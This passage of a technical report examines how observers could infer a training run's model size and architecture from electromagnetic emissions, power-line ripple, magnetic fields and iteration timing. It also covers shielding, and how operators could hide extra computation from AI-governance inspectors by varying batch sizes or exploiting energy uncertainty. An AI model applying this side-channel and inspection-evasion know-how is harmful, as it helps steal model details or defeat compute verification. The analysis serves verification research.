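None of these three groups tested a populated rack. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports the ModelSpy result, but Xiao and colleagues measured computers that each had one consumer GPU. They say models split across several GPUs remain a challenge because each GPU may emit the pattern of a different layer. They suggest using several antennas to separate the sources but leave this to future work.

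The sampling rate is unlikely to be the obstacle. After processing, ModelSpy has 10,000 readings a second, or about 160 for the forward pass of one Llama 3 layer, though a layer in the 80-layer example would yield only about four.

Interference is a more serious problem. In Xiao's test, a Wi-Fi access point transmitting near the antenna's frequency lowered the accuracy noticeably at 1 meter but hardly at all at 2 meters. In a server with eight GPUs, the interference comes from identical GPUs centimeters from the target. They radiate in the same band as the target, so tuning the antenna more carefully would not remove the interference.

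But GPUs in the same tensor group run the same layer together, so an observer might not need to separate their signals. Their clock signals would reinforce and cancel one another at random as their frequencies shifted. ModelSpy averages 800 raw readings into one, which by a rough calculation would reduce these fluctuations to about 4% of the received power. A layer pattern that all eight GPUs shared could stand out above that. A rack-level attack is therefore plausible if the GPUs' clocks vary independently and the signal gets out of the metal server case.

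### Ripple on shared wiring

An observer without an antenna can pick up a high-frequency signal from the building's own wiring. In *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, Islam and Ren (2018) studied buildings where several companies, or tenants, share power equipment for their servers. They examined whether a malicious tenant could tell when the others were using the most power, to overload the supply at that moment.

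By Ohm's law, the voltage at a tenant's outlet is

V = V_UPS − R × (the sum of all servers' currents)

where V_UPS is the voltage leaving the backup supply and R is the resistance of the shared cable. In principle, a drop in voltage reveals the other tenants' load. In practice, V_UPS wandered by several volts, while the load changed the voltage by only a few thousandths of a volt.

Islam and Ren found a cleaner signal at higher frequencies. The input stage of a server's power supply switches on and off 40,000 to 100,000 times a second to shape the current it draws. The switching leaves a ripple on the shared cable at the same frequency, where V_UPS contributes almost nothing. The ripple gets stronger as the server draws more power. Different models of power supply switch at different frequencies, so an observer can often tell groups of servers apart.

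Islam and Ren tested this for 12 hours on 13 servers connected to one rack's power distribution unit. The ripple correlated with the power use of each of the other three tenants at 0.90 to 0.98. The servers had ordinary processors, and the setup's total capacity was 1,250 W, less than two 700 W accelerators would need. Islam and Ren also derived equations for separating the loads in the three-phase wiring of large data centers.

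#### Whether the ripple can follow a layer

Islam and Ren analyzed the voltage in one-second pieces, which was enough for their purpose. An average layer takes about one second to run on the slow processor that Gao and colleagues studied, but far less on an accelerator. The pieces could be much shorter, since the ripple from one group of power supplies occupies a band about 1 kHz wide, which in theory can carry changes lasting about a millisecond.

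A short window makes it harder to tell similar power supplies apart. Two units of the same model that switch 50 Hz apart look like a single source unless the window lasts at least 20 milliseconds, which is longer than the roughly 16 milliseconds that the forward pass of a Llama 3 layer takes. An observer could follow slower changes in each unit, but fast changes only in the whole group.

The power supply is a bigger limit. The stage that makes the ripple is on the mains side of the supply's capacitors, so a 60 Hz layer rhythm reaches it at only about 12% of its original strength, by the earlier 7 Hz estimate. For a GPU whose power varies by 100 W around 700 W, that leaves a variation of about 12 W, or 1.7%.

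The effect on the ripple would be even smaller. In Islam and Ren's plot for a single server, the ripple's strength rose by less than a tenth as the server's power rose from about 70 to 120 W. At that sensitivity, a layer would change the ripple by around 0.2%. The ripple also pulses with the mains current, which would make a rhythm near 60 Hz harder to recognize. Islam and Ren did not measure how quickly the ripple follows a change in load, so these figures are estimates.

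The channel is better suited to detecting training iterations. Llama 3's cycle of about 6 seconds would keep 96% of its strength with a one-second window, and a tenant could record it without the target's permission. But the tenant and the target must share wiring, and a company whose training run fills a building has no other tenants there. High-power supplies often alternate between two switching stages, which spreads the ripple over a wider band and weakens it. With direct-current distribution, racks would no longer need this input stage, although their remaining converters would produce their own ripples.

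### Shielding and filtering

Most of the available shielding figures come from MIRI's survey, which is based on three weeks of research and covers data that a host smuggles out on purpose, not accidental leaks. A transmitter's builder can choose its frequency and power to suit the gaps in a shield, while a GPU's accidental emissions aren't tuned to those gaps. A shield that stops a deliberate signal should therefore also stop a leak of the same strength and frequency.

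Metal is very effective at blocking radio-frequency signals. MIRI cites tests in which enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification reduced signals between 100 MHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels. That cuts the field to one hundred-thousandth, the same reduction as moving an antenna from 1 meter to 100 kilometers away in open space. This is hard to achieve with AI racks because they need openings for air, cooling water and cables. MIRI therefore proposes a simpler sheet-metal enclosure around a group of eight racks, combined with jamming, sensors and power filters. It estimates that the equipment would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks.

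Even much weaker shielding would defeat an attack like ModelSpy in most positions. Shielding of 20 decibels cuts the field to a tenth, so a 6-meter range would shrink to about 60 centimeters. Ordinary computer cases help too. MIRI describes an experiment in which a program deliberately sent data by varying a computer's memory traffic. The signal carried more than 8 meters from a case with a glass panel but only about 3 meters from a metal one.

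Low-frequency magnetic fields are much harder to block. MIRI cites measurements in which the field that passed through a centimeter of copper hardly varied with frequency below 200 Hz and had disappeared by 100 kHz. The layer rhythm of a run like Llama 3's is 30–60 Hz, which is in the range that gets through. In another experiment, software sent 40 bits a second through a metal enclosure to a magnetic sensor 1.5 meters away by changing the load on a processor.

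MIRI leaves magnetic channels out of its defenses because they carry so little data. But at 40 bits a second, a program designed to transmit the 2,700-bit architecture description given earlier would need just over a minute. An ordinary training run would reveal far less in that time.

Power-line filters have a similar gap. They must pass the mains frequency without wasting energy, and MIRI notes that even filters made for secure facilities usually let through signals in the kilohertz range. Such a filter could remove the ripple that Islam and Ren used, but it would let through the power variations from iterations and slow layers.

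An enclosure does not block signals from reaching a sensor inside it. If inspectors fixed a magnetic sensor to a rack's supply bar, the sensor could record the changes in current as the model's layers ran, before the power supply smoothed them out, with little interference from the next rack.

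## What an iteration-level signal reveals about the model

At a switchboard or grid connection, an observer would usually have only the iteration cycle and its coarse shape. The observer could measure the cycle's length precisely, because a day's recording of a six-second cycle contains about 14,000 repetitions. But many features of a run affect that length. Kimpson and colleagues name the model's size, the amount of data per iteration, the division of work between accelerators, the network that connects them, and the hardware.

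### Working backward from the iteration time

Rearranging the earlier formula for iteration time gives

N × B = T × n × u / 6

where N is the number of weights, B the number of tokens per iteration, T the iteration time, n the number of accelerators and u the useful operations each one performs per second.

For Llama 3's main configuration, T is 6.2 seconds, n is 16,384 and u is 400 trillion, so the parameter count multiplied by the number of tokens per iteration is about 6.8 × 10¹⁸. An observer who knew T, n and u exactly would still have one equation with those two unknowns.

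| Weights | Tokens per iteration | Iteration time |
|---|---|---|
| 810 billion | 8.4 million | 6.2 s |
| 405 billion (Llama 3) | 16.8 million | 6.2 s |
| 202.5 billion | 33.6 million | 6.2 s |
| 101 billion | 67.2 million | 6.2 s |

A longer recording can't separate these four combinations, because they all predict the same time.

The observer wouldn't know the efficiency exactly either. Meta's 400 trillion operations a second is about 40% of an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. If the observer knows only that the efficiency is between 30% and 50%, the product could be anywhere from 5.0 to 8.4 × 10¹⁸. Even if the observer knows the number of tokens, the model could then have 300 to 500 billion weights. Some training programs also run each forward pass twice to save memory, which raises the number of operations per weight and token from six to eight. Allowing for that lowers the bottom of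 the range to 225 billion.

An outsider may also have to estimate the number of accelerators from the site's power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports that servers with eight H100s each, rated at 10.2 kW, drew no more than 76% of that on average, even during demanding training jobs. Dividing the electricity used by a site's servers by their rated power would therefore undercount them by about a quarter.

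Mixture-of-experts models add a larger error, because N in the formula covers only the weights the model uses for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models Wang and colleagues recorded, has about 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion per token. Judged by its iteration time, it would look like a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with about 3 billion weights.

Measuring energy instead of time mostly returns the same product. Wang and colleagues model the energy of one iteration as

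E = c₁NB + c₂SB + c₃

where S is the sequence length and the other constants depend on the hardware and software. The formula predicted the energy of fine-tuning runs well, including at settings that the researchers had left out when fitting it. In a large run with short sequences, the first term dominates, and it contains only N × B. The measurements come from jobs on four GPUs, so the constants might differ on a large cluster.

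### What the coarse shape adds

Average power is little help in estimating the model's size. In the data that Newkirk and colleagues analyzed, servers training models with 13, 70 and 175 billion weights drew 7.79, 7.73 and 7.67 kW each. Power per server varied more with the number of servers. Training the same 70-billion-weight model took 6.78 kW on a single server, 7.73 kW per server on eight and 5.91 kW per server on 64. The 64-server job lasted only about two minutes, so its start-up phase probably lowered the average.

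The shape of the trace might at least distinguish broad classes of model. Newkirk and colleagues found that convolutional image networks drew nearly constant power, while transformers alternated between high and low levels. They attribute the difference to how the larger models divide their work among GPUs. However, their transformer example has one reading about every two seconds, and an iteration of that job would take about 0.7 seconds at Llama 3's efficiency, so the drops in the trace can't accurately represent individual iterations.

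*Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) gives a further reason for caution about inferring a model's architecture from its power profile. When FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting network, ran on A100 GPUs, its power fluctuated widely and regularly fell back to a baseline. On H100s, the power stayed in a narrower range without these drops. ResNet, a convolutional network, had a profile on A100s similar to FourCastNet's. Giving each GPU less data at a time narrowed the range of fluctuation further.

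### Separating model size from batch size

An observer who could count micro-batches, the third level of detail, could calculate the number of tokens more directly. If an observer of Llama 3's training counted 16 micro-batches per iteration and knew that each of the 128 copies of the model processed one 8,192-token sequence at a time, the total would be 16 × 8,192 × 128, or 16.8 million tokens. Dividing the product of weights and tokens by this total gives 405 billion weights. But if each micro-batch contained two sequences, the same count would imply 33.6 million tokens and half as many weights.

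The gradient exchange offers another way to estimate N, because its size depends on the number of weights and not on the number of tokens. With a common method, each GPU sends about twice the gradients it holds, which takes

t = 2bN / (MW)

where b is the number of bytes per gradient, M the number of GPUs that share one copy of the model and W the speed of each GPU's network link. With two-byte gradients, 128 GPUs per copy and links of 50 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes 0.25 seconds for 405 billion weights and 0.13 seconds for half as many.

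An observer can infer the number of weights from the pause only if the GPUs stop computing during the exchange, which Llama 3's software was designed to avoid. If overlap hid four-fifths of the exchange, the visible pause would last 0.05 seconds, and the observer would infer 81 billion weights. Full sharding spreads the traffic through the iteration and may leave no single pause to measure. Waiting for a slow GPU lengthens the pause, which would make the observer's estimate too high.

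In a mixture-of-experts model, the exchange covers all the weights, while the arithmetic uses only the active ones. A long exchange after relatively little arithmetic could therefore point to such a model, but a slow network would produce the same pattern.

### Changes during a run

When the operator changes the batch size, the observer can compare two iteration times. If doubling the number of tokens raises the time from 3.3 to 6.2 seconds, then 2.9 seconds of the original iteration scaled with the data and the other 0.4 seconds were fixed. The observer can use the fixed part to estimate the exchange time without finding a pause in the trace, though the estimate still misses any communication that overlaps with computing. The part that scales still gives only the product N × B. The comparison also assumes that the number of GPUs stays the same, because doubling both the data and the GPUs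 hardly changes the iteration time.

Deliberately varying the batch size can hide a training run. Kimpson and colleagues simulated an operator who randomly changed the number of micro-batches from one iteration to the next. The most extreme version of their main scheme hid training in 55% of five-minute recordings, but in a small test it needed 267% more data to train a model equally well. This variation could even help someone studying the architecture. Iteration times would differ by whole multiples of the time one micro-batch takes, so an observer who could time each iteration might work out that time.

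#### Longer sequences

The most informative change may be an increase in context length, the amount of text that the model processes at once. Newkirk and colleagues use this formula for the operations in one iteration of a transformer:

96 × G × S × L × H² × (1 + S/6H + V/16LH)

G is the number of sequences, S their length, L the number of layers, H the width and V the vocabulary size. The term S/6H comes from attention and depends on the width but not on the number of layers.

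Suppose the sequence length changes from S₁ to S₂ while the number of tokens per iteration stays the same. If R is the new iteration time divided by the old one, and the vocabulary term is small enough to ignore, then

H = (S₂ − R × S₁) / (6 × (R − 1))

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained first on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, then extended the context to 128,000. The formula predicts that such a change makes each iteration 2.15 times as long for a model with a width of 16,384, the width of the largest Llama 3 model. An observer who measured that ratio could recover the width without knowing the number of weights.

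But the estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If the efficiency fell enough to make iterations 10% longer, the calculated width would be about 13,600. If the software skipped the half of the attention work that a language model doesn't need, the calculated width would be about 32,800, twice the true value. Long sequences also take more memory, so the operator usually has to split each sequence among GPUs. That adds communication and changes the efficiency, which the estimate requires to stay constant.

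#### Checkpoints and restarts

A checkpoint's size depends on the model's total number of weights, including those in experts that are rarely active. In the fine-tuning runs that Wang and colleagues recorded, computing largely stopped while the software saved the model, and power dropped to a steady low level. If the software saves 12 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a 405-billion-weight model takes up about 4.9 terabytes. Writing it at one terabyte a second would take about five seconds.

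The observer would need to know the storage speed and the file format, and the GPUs would have to wait until the software had saved everything. Many training programs avoid that wait by copying the data to ordinary memory and writing it to storage in the background. If the checkpoint is divided evenly among 16,384 GPUs, each one copies only about 0.3 gigabytes. The pause would be short and depend mainly on the servers' hardware.

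A restart could reveal how many GPUs share one copy of the model. If a fault takes a copy out of service and the run resumes with 127 copies instead of 128, the run's power falls by about 0.8%, which is the power drawn by 128 GPUs. If each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, those 128 GPUs have about 10 terabytes in total. At 16 bytes per weight, which covers the weights, gradients and optimizer state, a copy could have at most 640 billion weights.

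That limit assumes that each copy holds its own full set of weights, gradients and optimizer records. If the copies split the gradients and optimizer records among themselves, each has to hold little more than its two-byte weights, and the limit rises to about 5 trillion. If the operator replaces the faulty servers with spares, the power returns to its old level and the observer learns nothing about the size of a copy.

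### Knowledge of common designs

Knowing how many tokens developers usually use per iteration can narrow the possible model sizes considerably. If the number is about 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 million, the product of weights and tokens per iteration measured for Llama 3 leaves five possible sizes, from about 100 billion to 1.6 trillion weights. Each size is twice the one before, so a 25% error in efficiency would not usually cause one to be mistaken for another.

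The length of the whole run can help to choose among the five. Llama 3's largest model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 67 days of uninterrupted computing at the rate above. Dividing the operations by six gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the number of weights multiplied by the total number of tokens. This isn't independent evidence about the model's size, because the run's length is only the iteration time multiplied by the number of iterations. It becomes useful if the observer can guess the ratio of tokens to weights, r, since

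N = √(6.3 × 10²⁴ / r)

| Tokens per weight | Implied number of weights |
|---|---|
| 20, a common rule of thumb | 560 billion |
| 38.5, the actual ratio | 405 billion |
| 100 | 250 billion |
| 1,900, about the ratio for Llama 3's smallest model | 58 billion |

The square root makes the result less sensitive to a wrong guess. An observer who expected 20 to 40 tokens per weight would correctly choose 405 billion from the list of five. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that Meta trained its smaller models for much longer than such a rule recommends, to make them better for their size. A developer who did the same with a large model would lead the observer to the wrong answer. The trace supplies only the amount of computing, so much of the apparent precision comes from the observer's assumptions about the developer.

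### Why repeated layers limit what an observer can learn

Even if a trace showed individual layers, it would reveal less about a transformer than about a convolutional network. A convolutional network's layers differ in size and kind, and Maia and colleagues corrected their estimates by using the way each layer's output fits the next. A standard transformer repeats almost the same layer throughout. This repetition makes a layer easier to detect, because every pass through Llama 3 contains 126 examples, but the observer learns mainly how many layers there are and how long each one takes.

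An observer who already knew the total number of weights could still use the layer count to work out the model's width. A layer in a conventional transformer has about 12H² weights, where H is the width, so a model with 405 billion weights could have 126 layers with a width of 16,384, or 63 layers with a width of about 23,200.

The duration is harder to use because it depends on both the width and the amount of data. A layer's forward pass in Llama 3 takes 16 milliseconds. An observer who knew that eight GPUs were processing a micro-batch of 8,192 tokens could use that time to calculate a width of about 16,400. If the micro-batch contained twice as many tokens, the same duration would correspond to a width of about 11,600.

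Other dimensions barely affect the total time. The number of attention heads doesn't appear in the operation count, since dividing a layer's width among more heads leaves the arithmetic nearly unchanged. For a model of Llama 3's size, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens adds about 0.4%. An observer would also have to assume the usual proportions between the attention and feed-forward parts, unless the trace was detailed enough to time them separately.

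### Ten candidates or none

An observer needs only 3.3 bits of information to tell which of ten equally likely training configurations a cluster is running. Suppose each configuration has a known model, batch size and number of GPUs, and their predicted iteration times run from 2 to 20 seconds, each about 29% longer than the one before. If the observer knows only that the efficiency is between 30% and 50%, a measured time will typically fit two or three configurations. To identify one, the observer would need to know the efficiency to within about 13%.

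The task becomes much harder if the list gives only the models and not their batch sizes. Suppose each of the ten models could run with any of five batch sizes, each double the previous one. The possible iteration times for a single model would then span a factor of 16, which is more than the range of times across the whole original list. Most measured times would fit several models, and a time measured from a model that wasn't on the list would almost always fit one of them too.

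Stored example traces could replace the uncertain efficiency estimate. On single H200s, Kimpson compared new traces with recordings of permitted work, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes recordings of 17 known models, with ten runs of each in every configuration. Doing the same for a cluster would require running every candidate model on thousands of similar accelerators, with the work divided in the same way. An inspector might be able to ask the host for these runs, but would then have to trust the recordings. Kimpson considered the case of an operator who secretly trains a model while the inspector records the reference trace.

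An observer with no list of candidate designs faces far more possibilities. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called Cache Telepathy, which monitors how a program uses a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. The attack reduced the possible designs for VGG-16, an image network, from 5.4 × 10¹² to 16, and those for ResNet-50 from 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512. These reductions amount to about 38 and 146 bits of information about the design, respectively. The attack obtained this much information because the cache revealed the dimensions of individual matrix multiplications, which an iteration time combines into a single number.

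An inspector with a full declaration from the host has closer to one candidate architecture to consider. The iteration time can show that the declaration is badly wrong about the amount of computing, but it can't confirm the architecture, because a host who declared 405 billion weights and 16.8 million tokens could be training a model half that size on twice as many tokens.

### Bounding computation from total energy

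An operator who wants to deceive an inspector can make even the amount of computing uncertain. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues use the possible variation in energy per operation to put the worst case for hidden work at 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the declared number format.

On an A100, 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, mostly depending on the values being multiplied. An operator can choose values that use little energy, let the inspector assume expensive ones, and spend the difference on hidden 8-bit operations at as little as 0.51 picojoules each. If the declared work takes up a fraction h of the machine's capacity, the hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, can't exceed either of two limits:

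- energy: h × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26
- time: 2 × (1 − h)

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip uses for things other than the declared and hidden work. The 2 reflects the A100's double speed in 8-bit arithmetic. More declared work lets the operator conceal more energy use but leaves less time for hidden work. The two limits are equal when h is 0.42, which gives 1.16.

That is an upper limit, which a real operator might not reach. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also built matched pairs of honest and cheating runs that used the same total energy. In the most successful pair, the declared work used about 0.22 of the machine's capacity and the hidden work 0.41, so the machine did nearly three times as many operations as the operator declared.

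The worst case falls to 0.34 if the inspector can also rerun the declared work on similar hardware at the same clock speed. It falls to 0.071 if the hidden work must also resemble one of two transformer workloads that the researchers measured, and to 0.059 if the inspector can also assume that the chip was never cold and idle. But matching the clock speed requires a trusted way to observe it, and the paper says that no such method is ready. Without one, rerunning the work leaves the worst case at about 1.

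The researchers measured A100s one at a time and give no equivalent limit for a whole facility, where an operator could also choose how to spread the declared work among chips. These figures assume an operator who sets out to deceive. Someone spying on an ordinary training run would face the smaller uncertainty about efficiency described above.

### Experiments on more than one accelerator

No published experiment appears to have recovered a model's architecture from the combined signal of several accelerators. Copos and Peisert recognized known programs through a rack's power supply, but the programs ran on ordinary processors. Newkirk and colleagues compared classes of models on eight-GPU servers and didn't try to infer their architectures. Kimpson and colleagues detected training only in simulated facilities.

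Better data may come soon. Kimpson and colleagues plan multi-GPU measurements, and Wang and colleagues intend to expand their dataset with training across several servers and readings from whole facilities. A demanding test would include pairs of models with the same iteration time, such as one with 8 billion weights and another with 4 billion that processes twice as many tokens per iteration. A method that could tell such pairs apart, for models not used to develop it, would have to be using information other than the iteration time.
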